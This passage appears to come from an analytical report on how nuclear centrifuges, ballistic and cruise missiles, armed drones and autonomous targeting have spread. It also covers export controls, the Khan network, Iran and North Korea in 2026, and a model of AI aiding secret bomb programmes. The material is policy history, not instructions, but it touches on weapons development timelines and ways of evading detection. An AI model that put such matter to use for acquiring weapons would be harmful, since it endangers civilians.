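Governments have also tried to slow the spread of the bomb by controlling exports of nuclear equipment, but these controls don't seem to explain the slowdown. Getting the bomb material is usually the hardest step, and the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, suggests that countries without foreign suppliers did not struggle to make this material.

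The wartime American bomb project dropped the centrifuge in 1944 because its chosen expert could not make it work well enough. Soviet researchers solved the problem by 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists, including the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. In *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts that Zippe went west and promoted the machine after the Soviet Union released him in 1956. The United States hired him in 1958 to reproduce the Soviet design, and then published his reports.

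Two years later American officials realised that the centrifuge could help other countries get the bomb, and tried to make the research secret. According to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's 2014 collection *Moving Beyond Pretense*, American delegations visited every centrifuge programme in the West and all agreed to secrecy, but the reports were already in circulation. Within a decade nine countries had working centrifuges. The National Security Archive notes that the secrecy understanding was in force when A.Q. Khan stole the technology that Pakistan and later Iran used.

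Kemp gives these figures for the twenty countries that have acquired centrifuges:

| Programme | Largest technical staff | Time to a design ready for mass production |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, from 1960 | 15 each | About 15 months |
| Australia, from 1965, the slowest unaided programme | 6 | Almost 6 years |
| Average of unaided programmes with known dates | Typically 10 to 20 engineers | 25 months, give or take 11 |

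Fourteen of the twenty centrifuge programs built a machine good enough for making weapons without foreign help. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without any materials that export controls could block.

These figures are probably too low, since they leave out countries that tried and failed. They also cover only the time to a proven machine, after which a country still has to build and run a plant full of such machines and design a weapon. The 25 months therefore don't contradict Hymans's 17 years, because they measure a much smaller achievement. But they do weaken the idea that export controls have kept the bomb from countries that wanted it.

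Kemp would keep the controls. He thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and other ways to make bomb material (Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014), and that they hinder badly organised countries such as Libya and Iraq.

Buying on the black market may have slowed some countries down. Khan's stolen drawings were incomplete and described an advanced centrifuge that was hard to make. Pakistan dropped its plan for a simpler one and took six years to get the advanced one working. Khan then sold the same design to Iran and Libya. Montgomery's 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, adds that the customers' shared parts gave intelligence agencies a trail to follow. By 2003 American and British agencies had penetrated the network deeply enough to track one shipment to Libya from the factory. Montgomery counts the affair as a success for non-proliferation.

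Countries that worked alone left no such trail. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States did not learn of it for 34 years. Any list of projects could therefore be missing some. These are more likely to be failures, because a hidden success would probably have come to light eventually. Including them would lower the success rate since 1970.

### Management, and who still wanted a bomb

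Hymans attributes the slowdown to bad management in most later projects. In the first four nuclear powers, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work, even under Stalin, and professional pride and patriotism motivated them. Most later projects began in countries where one leader ruled through personal loyalty and no institution could stop that leader from overruling the engineers. Hymans argues that in such countries, the leaders who most want a bomb also interfere the most, which delays it.

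China looks like a counterexample because it was poor, isolated and in turmoil, yet it tested a bomb nine years after it began, three years ahead of its target. Hymans attributes this to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political loyalty. "I'm willing to serve the experts and their work," Nie used to say. If the project had only kept to its schedule, the test would have been due in 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's campaign was sending scientists to work on pig farms. China's nuclear submarine project ran into that problem.

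Iraq had money, trained people and a strong start, but still failed to build a nuclear weapon. In May 1987 Saddam Hussein's relative Hussein Kamel took over the project. He abandoned its method of enriching uranium in favour of centrifuges. He also bought from unreliable foreign suppliers and frightened the scientists with impossible deadlines. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb from a small stock of foreign-supplied uranium, but made almost no progress.

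The China case also shows a weakness in the theory, because Hymans can credit an exceptional manager when a badly governed country succeeds and blame its institutions when it fails. He claims only a tendency, so an exception does not refute him, but 17 cases are too few to test a tendency well. Montgomery cites other researchers who independently found that governments built around one leader pursue the bomb more often and succeed less often, although military regimes are an exception.

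Hymans also argues against two simpler explanations, that later leaders did not really want a bomb and that their countries were too poor. He replies to the first that his list includes only governments that had committed themselves, and that wavering did not ruin every project. Several French prime ministers tried to ignore the decision of 1954, and France still had a bomb within six years. As for poverty, the countries that failed were on average considerably richer per head than those that succeeded.

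Kemp puts more weight on motive than Hymans does. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries able to build a bomb have not done so, apparently content to know that they could. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges by themselves and went no further. Many such countries have close ties with the United States and no enemy dangerous enough to justify losing those ties by building a bomb.

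The slowdown probably came from changes in both which governments were trying to build a bomb and how they went about it. By the 1970s, most rich, well-run countries had a bomb, an ally with one, or a treaty obligation that they took seriously. The governments still trying were mostly more isolated and often worse at running large technical projects.

### Iran and North Korea in late 2026

If Hymans has classified it correctly, Iran's project is now 41 years old and has produced no known bomb. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites over 12 days. That year Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA but has never let the agency inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds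 that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The June bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. More nuclear facilities came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had also raised the possibility of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, according to *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear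 bomb* (Stephen N R).

In 2013 Hymans warned that bombing Iran could speed up its nuclear programme. He suspected that the programme had been slow because the country's best scientists were reluctant to build a bomb for its clerical rulers, and that an attack would rally those scientists. Kemp's comparison of Syria with Iraq also suggests that bombing works poorly against a country that can rebuild by itself. The strikes on Iran have now tested both arguments, but inspectors are shut out, so nobody can judge the result from public evidence.

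North Korea succeeded in building centrifuges where Libya failed, although both dealt with Khan. It chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Those centrifuges have added to its stockpile, but Montgomery notes that its 2006 test used plutonium, so Khan's network did not speed up its first test. No other country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons since, and there were still nine nuclear powers in 2025. Kemp thought North Korea and Iran were the countries most likely to sell a complete enrichment plant. A buyer could skip much of the work that Libya failed to complete.

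### Will AI make it easier?

Capable AI models might supply some of the expertise that earlier projects lacked, but Montgomery doubts that this will change much. He argues that a new user must obtain a technology, get it working and fit it into a larger programme, while rival governments react. Several countries obtained centrifuge technology but struggled with the later steps. He expects AI to face similar obstacles, and to help inspectors as well as the countries they inspect. A model might speed up the design of centrifuge parts, for instance, or help find the sites where they are made. Detection results have been mixed so far, and one attempt to use machine learning to find suspicious activity in news articles missed known cases.

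*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) replies to him directly, arguing that past technologies were specialised hardware, whereas AI is general-purpose software that companies improve for commercial reasons and that many people already know how to use. AI may also pass on some tacit knowledge. Detection has tended to improve in bursts after a scandal, as it did after Iraq and Khan.

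The paper models this race by scoring the technology that helps a state build a bomb in secret and the technology that helps others detect it. The gap between the two scores sets the chance that a secret project goes undetected. In the model, states begin secret attempts at a rate of 5 per cent a year, or half an attempt per decade on average. In the mildest scenario about a third of attempts go undetected, so the expected number of undetected attempts per decade is 0.17 and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or 16 per cent.

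The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. In the last two columns, states also make up to four times as many attempts once hiding becomes much easier.

| Scenario | Concealment technology doubles every | Fixed rate of attempts | Attempts rise when hiding is easy | Same, with a crash programme to improve detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
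| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The paper presents these numbers as a way to think about the problem, not as a prediction. The alarming 76 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that attempts could quadruple, which the paper considers plausible but cannot support with a precedent. The mildest scenario, however, assumes that AI models stop improving at about the level of a capable graduate student, which the leading models had already passed in mathematics by late 2026.

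The model counts undetected attempts, whether or not they produce a bomb. Iraq's project went unnoticed for years without producing a usable weapon. If only three in ten attempts succeeded, as on Hymans's list since 1970, the 76 per cent would become about a 35 per cent chance of a new nuclear power. The most important question is whether AI would change that success rate, which the model doesn't address.

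Hymans's cases suggest that AI would help a country like Yugoslavia, which lost its experts to the West and could have used AI in place of some of them. AI would do less for a country like Iraq, which had the experts but whose leaders kept overruling them. It might also do little for a leader who can't tell good advice from bad. Argentina's president Juan Perón built an island laboratory for Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, and announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. By backing Richter, Perón had already lost the support of the Argentine physicists who could have told him that Richter had misread his experiment.

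## How did missiles and armed drones spread, and what did export controls change?

A country that can't build a missile or an armed drone can often buy one, so how fast these weapons spread depends heavily on who is willing to sell them. By contrast, no government is known to have sold a finished nuclear weapon, so every new nuclear power has had to build its own. Since 1987, a group of governments has tried to slow the spread of missiles and drones by agreeing on what not to sell.

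### The Scud chain

Germany was the first country to use ballistic missiles in war, firing V-2 rockets at Paris and London in September 1944. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in its flight and then coasts to the target, whereas a cruise missile flies there under power, like an aircraft. In the 1950s the Soviet Union developed the Scud, a short-range ballistic missile that it later supplied to friendly governments.

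*North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Wertz and Lewis 2013, updated by Lewis in 2024) traces how the Scud reached North Korea. The Soviet Union sent Scuds to Egypt before the 1973 war with Israel. It gave North Korea anti-aircraft missiles, short-range rockets and anti-ship missiles, but did not help it make them. North Korea set up factories for them in the 1970s anyway, probably with Chinese assistance. It then joined a Chinese project to develop a 600-kilometre missile, but the project ended after two years when its main backer in the Chinese military leadership lost his post. So North Korea turned to Egypt, which no longer received Soviet arms and needed help to maintain and produce its Soviet missiles. As part of that cooperation, Egypt gave North Korea two Scuds and their launch vehicles to copy.

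Accounts differ on when the shipment took place. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea's Nuclear-Capable Missiles* dates it to 1976, while Wertz and Lewis put it in 1982 or 1983. North Korea first tested its own version in 1984, according to an earlier edition of their briefing, NCNK (2017). The missile, which North Korea calls the Hwasong-5, entered service in 1986, according to CSIS's *Hwasong-5*. North Korea therefore took either about eight years or about two to go from receiving a sample to testing a copy. Two years would be very fast for a poor country making its first ballistic missile.

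Some rocket engineers doubt that North Korea did most of the work on its missiles itself. Robert Schmucker, one of these engineers, argued that foreign support had made real reverse engineering (working out how to build something by studying a sample) unnecessary, and that nearly everything came from Russia. Schiller and Schmucker (2016) date massive help from Soviet and Russian organisations to the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat* also questions the usual account. In 1999, however, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had started with a copy of the Scud and then developed longer-range missiles of its own design.

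Those who doubt that North Korea copied the Scud alone point out that its missiles closely resemble Soviet ones and that it tested them very rarely. Their opponents reply that the designs often differ in important ways, and that North Korea invested heavily in precision machine tools and was willing to field barely tested missiles. Soviet help in the late 1980s would have come too late to explain a first test in 1984, but it could explain the longer-range missiles that followed in quick succession. If Soviet engineers did the hard parts, the Scud is good evidence of how fast a willing supplier can pass on a capability, but not of how fast a poor country can copy one alone.

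North Korea soon became a seller, supplying hundreds of Scuds to Iran, Egypt, Libya and Syria and helping all of them except Libya to make their own. According to CSIS, Iran received about 120 of the North Korean version and a factory. Egypt, once North Korea's supplier, imported Scud technology from it after a project with Argentina and Iraq to develop another missile failed, according to NTI's *North Korea's Scud Story*. North Korea also enlarged the Scud engine to make the Nodong, a missile with a range of 1,200 kilometres, and exported it to Pakistan and Iran.

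Longer-range missiles took North Korea much longer. It probably obtained the design of a Soviet submarine missile in the chaos after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992, Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they tried to board a flight to North Korea. By 2003, satellites had reportedly photographed ten missiles of that type near Pyongyang, and North Korea appears to have fielded them without a flight test. When it tested them in 2016, probably only one launch succeeded. If acquiring a missile means having a version that works, North Korea acquired this one in 2016, about 13 years after it seemed to have it.

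North Korea had more success with a different Soviet engine. Ukraine arrested two North Koreans in 2011 for seeking classified information about rocket engines. North Korea ground-tested a version of the Soviet engine in 2016 and flew its first successful intercontinental missiles in 2017, 60 years after the Soviet Union flew the world's first.

### What the missile regime restricts

In 1987 seven rich industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit exports of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The Stimson Center's *UAV Export Controls and Regulatory Challenges* describes the regime's two categories. Category I covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members have agreed not to export these in most circumstances. Category II covers less sensitive systems that can fly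 at least 300 kilometres with any payload, and members have more freedom to export these.

North Korea's Scud has a range of about 300 kilometres and a warhead of at least 770 kilograms, so it falls in the agreement's Category I. But North Korea had put the missile into service the year before the agreement began. Because North Korea never joined, the agreement could stop members from supplying it but could not prevent it from supplying Iran or Syria.

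The United States therefore tried to negotiate with the seller, North Korea, and held five rounds of missile talks between 1996 and 2000. The Americans wanted a freeze to cover every Category I missile, including the Scud, while the North Koreans wanted it to cover only the larger missiles they were still developing. They also disagreed about inspections and compensation. They never reached a deal, and the next American administration abandoned the talks.

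There is little evidence on how much the control regime delayed anyone. The missile specialist Dennis Gormley, writing during the Obama administration, judged that missile controls had probably helped to keep the specialised skills and technologies needed for intercontinental missiles from spreading. North Korea's attempts to recruit Russian engineers and get engine secrets in Ukraine support this view, since they suggest that the country needed outside know-how and that governments blocked some of it. But North Korea flew intercontinental missiles within about a decade of Gormley's judgement, so the controls at most delayed it. Nobody can say how much of the delay the controls caused, because police work, poverty and the difficulty of the engineering also slowed North Korea.

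Restrictions have worked better when one supplier had something the buyer needed. In 1978, nine years before the Missile Technology Control Regime existed, South Korea agreed to limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres in return for American technical assistance.

### Cruise missiles

Gormley thought the controls on cruise missiles were weaker, and cruise missiles were already within reach of more countries. They can cost as little as a tenth of what ballistic missiles do, according to The Strategy Bridge. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee in 2002 described several overlapping ways to get them, so a country could switch to another if one failed. Its case study was the Soviet Styx anti-ship missile, which North Korea received after 1965 and was producing in its own factory in the 1970s.

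The counts of 70 or 75 countries with cruise missiles measure horizontal proliferation, which is how many countries have a weapon. Vertical proliferation is how advanced each country's weapons become. *Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) studies vertical proliferation using data on every land-attack cruise missile that national militaries deployed between 1991 and 2015.

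The factors that lead a country to acquire these missiles may also affect how sophisticated its missiles are. The team therefore used a model that first accounts for which countries acquire any land-attack cruise missiles, then estimates what makes some arsenals more sophisticated than others. Countries had more sophisticated missiles if they faced greater insecurity or had expertise from related technologies. Highly democratic and highly authoritarian countries both had more sophisticated missiles than those in between.

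Members of the missile regime also had more sophisticated arsenals. The regime restricts exports, but members can build whatever missiles they like for themselves. Membership may also make it easier to trade with other members, or countries with advanced missile industries may be more likely to join. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show how the controls affected countries outside the regime. It is, however, evidence against the idea that the regime held its own members back.

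### Armed drones before and after China started selling

The regime had a larger effect on armed drones, though not the one its founders intended. Here, "armed drones" means large, reusable aircraft controlled by a crew on the ground. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) gives their early history (MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance). The United States tested an armed Predator in early 2001 and made its first strike with one in Afghanistan that November. Britain received American Reapers in October 2007 and made its first strike the following May. Palestinians were reporting Israeli drone strikes by 2004, but Israeli officials first admitted to them in 2022, so relying on official statements would date Israel's armed drones 18 years too late.

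From 2011 through 2019, 18 more countries obtained armed drones, and 11 of them bought from China, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020; reprinted in Majalla). The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years.

The regime helps explain why, because its founders treated drones like missiles. In 1987 drones were mostly one-way machines for target practice or short-range surveillance. Large American drones such as the Reaper later fell into Category I. China was not a member but said it followed the guidelines, and it claimed its export drones fell just below the Category I limits. China also attached fewer conditions to its sales. A retired Chinese general said China did not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". American policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use drones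 unlawfully against their own people.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tested whether China's entry into the market changed which countries got armed drones. They built a dataset covering 1994 to 2019 to see what predicted whether a country pursued armed drones and whether it obtained them. Security threats such as terrorism mattered, and countries seeking status were more likely to pursue drones. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry. They estimate that a non-democracy was over eight times more likely than a democracy to get armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Nine of China's eleven customers were non-democracies when they first bought.

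Demand may explain part of the change, because several non-democracies in the Middle East went to war during the 2010s and would have wanted drones anyway. But later sales support the emphasis on supply. By 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the largest seller, and its customers included Poland, Romania and Croatia as well as Burkina Faso and Mali. Once a seller was willing to supply democracies, many of them bought too. Turkey belongs to the missile regime, but the regime's strict rule doesn't apply to its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, which carries far less than 500 kilograms.

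In July 2020 the United States decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which made Reapers easier to export. The change had little effect at first. *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, lists 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of those sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. The dataset covers 633 transfers of military drones of all kinds since 1995. Africa averaged about two transfers a year until 2019 and nearly 13 a year afterwards.

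The campaign group Drone Wars UK has repeatedly counted the countries that operate armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones. It counted 26 in its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), although four of those may not have had working drones. It counted 48 in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), and its November 2026 list has 54.

| Date | States with armed drones | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
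| End of 2010 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| End of 2019 | 21 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| May 2022 | 26 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK |
| November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

The two teams may have used different definitions, so the change from 21 to 26 is less reliable than the later ones. Other sources use different measures. Penn Global's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries in a decade, compared with the 11 countries that bought armed ones. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023.

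Assuming about 195 states could in principle buy armed drones, a rough estimate from the Drone Wars UK lists is that 5 per cent of those without them acquired them each year between May 2022 and March 2025. The rate then fell to about 2.5 per cent. The most eager buyers may already have bought, but some of the slowdown could be because other countries are still waiting to receive theirs. Drone Wars UK considers eight more countries close to having armed drones, and Canada, Denmark and India are waiting for deliveries in 2028 or later.

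The long quiet period before 2011 suggests that when only a few countries can make a weapon, they can hold back its spread for about a decade by rarely selling it. This restraint stops working when another producer starts to sell. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* also argues that the export control regime helped China enter the market. That is plausible, since American restraint left customers looking for another supplier, but China had its own reasons to build military drones and would probably have sold them eventually.

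Drones spread because of publicity as well as supply. CNAS attributes Turkey's rise as a drone exporter partly to good press from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and partly to quick delivery. Six countries acquired military drones for the first time in 2022, and all six bought Turkey's TB2. Success in war also increased demand for loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Manufacturers introduced them in the late 1980s, but they attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenia in 2020.

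### Can most countries actually use them?

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that fears about the spread of drones were greatly exaggerated. They challenged the common view that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. They argued that making advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other fields, and that using them takes further organisation and infrastructure, such as bases and trained staff. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and jet-style combat drones.

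Michael Horowitz's theory overlaps with this but leaves more room for rapid spread. It holds that adopters need both money and an organisation able to change. Money matters more when each unit is expensive and only the military has a use for the technology. Organisational change is easier for forces that experiment, define their main task broadly and are too young to have set habits. On this theory, a cheap weapon that needs little reorganisation should spread fast, while a weapon that needs a lot of reorganisation should spread slowly even among rich countries.

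The record since 2016 supports Gilli and Gilli's claim that large drones are hard to make, but not their conclusion about how drones would spread. India spent more than a decade on an armed drone and ended the project in January 2024. Indonesia cancelled its own after at least seven years. Russia, despite its large aircraft industry, did not bring its Orion into service until May 2020, more than 18 years after the first American strike. IISS (2026) reports that Middle Eastern states still buy larger drones abroad when their own programmes fall short. Most countries, however, acquired armed drones by buying them. Turkey built a successful drone and has since supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones.

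| Country | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | Orders Turkish drones, June 2020 | Uses them in war, autumn 2020 | A few months |
| Iraq | Receives Chinese drones, early 2015 | First strike, December 2015 | Under a year |
| Ukraine | Receives Turkish drones, spring 2019 | First strike, October 2021 | About two and a half years |
| Italy | United States approves arming its Reapers, 2015 | Armed Reapers operational, late 2023 | About 8 years |
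| Indonesia | Starts its own design | Cancels it, September 2022 | At least 7 years, with no armed drone |
| India | Starts its own design | Ends the project, January 2024 | More than 10 years, with no armed drone |

Several buyers struggled to adopt armed drones, as Gilli and Gilli had expected. An American military report suggested that by 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with one working CH-4, the Chinese drone it had used in 2015. Jordan bought six CH-4s in 2016, disliked their performance and put them up for sale. Niger received Turkish drones in May 2022, before it had finished training crews or building a base, but eventually got them working. In January 2026 a Nigerien drone strike on a crowded market killed 17 civilians.

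A buyer that lacks the organisation to operate drones can also hire outside help. Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew Azerbaijan's drones in 2020, because so little time passed between the order and their use in battle. Contractors probably also operate the drones at an airbase in eastern Libya. Qatar's pilots trained for four months, and the manufacturer promised two years of support. This can fit Horowitz's theory if using a supplier's crews counts as reducing the organisational demands of adoption, but a buyer that depends on them hasn't really fielded the weapon itself and could lose the use of it in a dispute with the supplier.

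The price difference fits the financial half of his theory. Croatia paid about $95 million for six Turkish drones with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million each. Canada agreed to pay $1.8 billion for 11 American SkyGuardians with ground stations and some weapons, or roughly $164 million each. The SkyGuardian is a much larger and more capable aircraft, but the cheaper drone was enough for the many governments that wanted to hit targets such as trucks.

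Neither theory deals much with rich countries that could have armed their drones sooner and chose not to. Germany ordered armed drones in 2022 after a long public debate. Budget trouble and political opposition delayed Italy's effort to arm its drones. France had flown unarmed Reapers since 2014. It began arming them in late 2019 and carried out its first strike in Mali two days after finishing its first test launch. France had spent most of those five years deciding whether to arm them. Gilli and Gilli's evidence that advanced countries were slow to adopt drones may therefore partly reflect politics.

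### The Shahed and its copies

The cheap one-way attack drone is a harder test for both theories. It flies to its target and is destroyed on impact, so it doesn't need a runway for landing, and the buyer doesn't have to train a pilot for each one. The best-known is the Iranian Shahed. Bondar (2026), in an analysis for the think tank CSIS, dates its first use to 2019, when Yemen's Houthi movement fired it at Saudi Arabia.

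Russia received its first Shahed drones in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered wreckage from one on 13 September. About two months later, Russian defence officials went to Iran to conclude a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drone in Russia. The factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, first assembled drones from Iranian components. In 2023 a second manufacturer began making a version with more parts from outside Iran. China showed a similar drone at an air show in 2024. The United States revealed its copy, LUCAS, in July 2025 at $35,000 each, according to Wikipedia's *Drone warfare*. Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* that the United States first used it in combat in the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026.

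| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Houthis first use the Shahed, 2019 | Russia receives its first Shaheds, August 2022 | About 3 years |
| Ukraine recovers the first wreckage, September 2022 | Russia concludes a production deal | About 2 months |
| Same | China displays its copy, 2024 | About 2 years |
| Same | United States reveals its copy, July 2025 | 34 months |
| Same | United States uses its copy in combat, February 2026 | 41 months |
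| Houthis first use the Shahed, 2019 | Same | 6 to 7 years |

These lags are much shorter than those for large drones that countries tried to build themselves. This is strong evidence that the industrial barrier Gilli and Gilli described is lower for simple weapons than they thought, since loitering munitions were among the types they examined. But the table includes only three followers, all with large arms industries, and Russia also had the Iranian design, Iranian components and a wartime need for the weapon. The table is therefore weak evidence that a small country without a willing supplier could copy a Shahed as quickly.

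The American lag is the most surprising, because the United States had copied a comparable weapon before. In 1944 it test-flew a copy of Germany's V-1 flying bomb four months after the first attacks on England. LUCAS appeared in public 34 months after the first Shahed wreckage turned up in Ukraine. Lower urgency is a more likely explanation than a loss of engineering skill. The United States was in a world war in 1944, while in 2022 it already had expensive missiles that did a similar job and was in no hurry to buy cheap ones. The date work on LUCAS began would show how much of the 34 months went on engineering.

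Organisation, which Horowitz emphasises, seems to matter more after a country acquires a weapon than before. The Shahed that Russia received in 2022 would have been much less effective by 2026, because Ukraine learned to jam its satellite navigation. A Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that jamming stopped nearly half of the drones in some night attacks. Russia has kept changing the drone in response. Bondar describes two factories that try different solutions, test them in battle and mass-produce the ones that work, in cycles that take weeks. In November 2023 one drone flew with a mobile-phone modem in a plastic box taped to its tail. Bondar argues that Russia, rather than Iran, has best mastered the Shahed, and that the United States is not organised to match Russia's pace.

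American plans now include moving drone production closer to the fighting. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports a $9 million contract for a company to prove that its robots can build the LUCAS drone at remote sites.

The missile regime barely restricts this trade. The Shahed flies hundreds of miles, but Bondar puts its original warhead at 118 pounds, about a tenth of the Category I threshold. Iran does not belong to the regime. Russia does, but the rules cover members' exports, not their purchases. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a 2026 review from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that one-way drones are becoming more like short-range missiles, that existing controls cover only parts of the threat, and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

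Controlling the components would also be difficult. The Shahed's original engine was an Iranian copy of a German one. When Russia wanted to depend less on Iran, its second factory switched to Chinese copies of the same German engine.

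## How fast is autonomous targeting spreading, and what do open research and commercial parts contribute?

The original Shahed flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch, so the spread of its copies is poor evidence of how fast autonomous targeting is spreading. Autonomous targeting is harder to track because wreckage can identify a drone but rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. Manufacturers also have a motive to exaggerate what their software does, and armies have reason to keep quiet.

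### Holding a target, searching an area, flying alone

With target-holding, a person picks the target, usually on a video screen, and machine vision (software that interprets camera images) keeps the weapon on it even if the radio link fails. With area search, a person sets the zone and the kinds of target, and the software picks what to attack. With whole-mission autonomy, the machine also finds its own way, reacts to what it meets and attacks with no human contact after launch. Whole-mission autonomy covers all four functions that Montgomery listed (moving, navigating, picking a target and firing), while target-holding covers only the last stretch of the flight.

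| Type of autonomy | Earliest public evidence | Later cases | Confidence in the earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-holding | American guided weapons, decades ago | Cheap Russian and Ukrainian drones since 2022 | High |
| Area search for radar transmitters | Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s | – | High |
| Area search for vehicles or people | Turkey's Kargu-2 in Libya, March 2020 | Russia's V2U, 2025; a Swedish test, January 2026 | Low |
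| Whole-mission autonomy | Russia's V2U, late 2025 | None well documented | Moderate |

The Harpy is a loitering munition that detects and attacks radar transmitters by itself. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) cites it as a reason not to call recent drones the first to choose their own targets. But the Harpy can identify a radar by its transmissions, whereas software that looks for a tank has to distinguish it from a tractor, a decoy or an already destroyed tank. This helps explain why weapons that search an area for vehicles came so much later.

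### Libya in 2020

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces fighting for the country's recognised government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, against retreating troops a year earlier. The panel said the drone could attack without a data link to its operator. News outlets soon presented this as the first time a machine had autonomously attacked people.

The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets at the time, or that one killed anybody. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said it strikes only on an operator's order. So there is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya in March 2020, but very little that it searched for targets there. Rival arms makers probably learned little from the panel's report, because STM was already advertising the drone's autonomous features.

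### Ukraine and Russia

Jamming has created most of the demand for autonomy in Ukraine. A drone that depends on a radio link often loses it close to the target, where jammers are strongest, and target-holding lets it finish the attack. Steckler (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, notes that American weapons have had this function for decades. The low price is new. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for about $300 per drone.

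In its March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, CSIS estimated that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes were still imprecise. CSIS described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical to decisions to attack.

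Russia now mass-produces cheap drones with target-holding. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how volunteers designed one of them, a simple one-way attack drone called the Molniya, in garage workshops. Reports of its use in battle began in May 2024, and the state then paid for mass production. In September 2025, about 16 months after those first reports, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second version, compared with 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, and a Lancet about $50,000. Every Molniya version now in mass production has basic target-holding.

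The Lancet shows how unreliable claims about autonomy can be. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and Russian reports described better AI guidance for the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person was probably flying the Lancet. But a Lancet operator has separately described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over at the end of an attack. Bondar found a nearly identical name, IRRA, on the software in ZALA's civilian drones, which monitor pipelines and help find wildfires, and infers that the military software shares its design.

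The best evidence for autonomy beyond target-holding concerns another Russian drone, the V2U. Bondar judges that it is probably the first fully autonomous drone Russia has fielded. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, so an operator could have had some contact with them, but those it intercepted in October and November had no means of communication.

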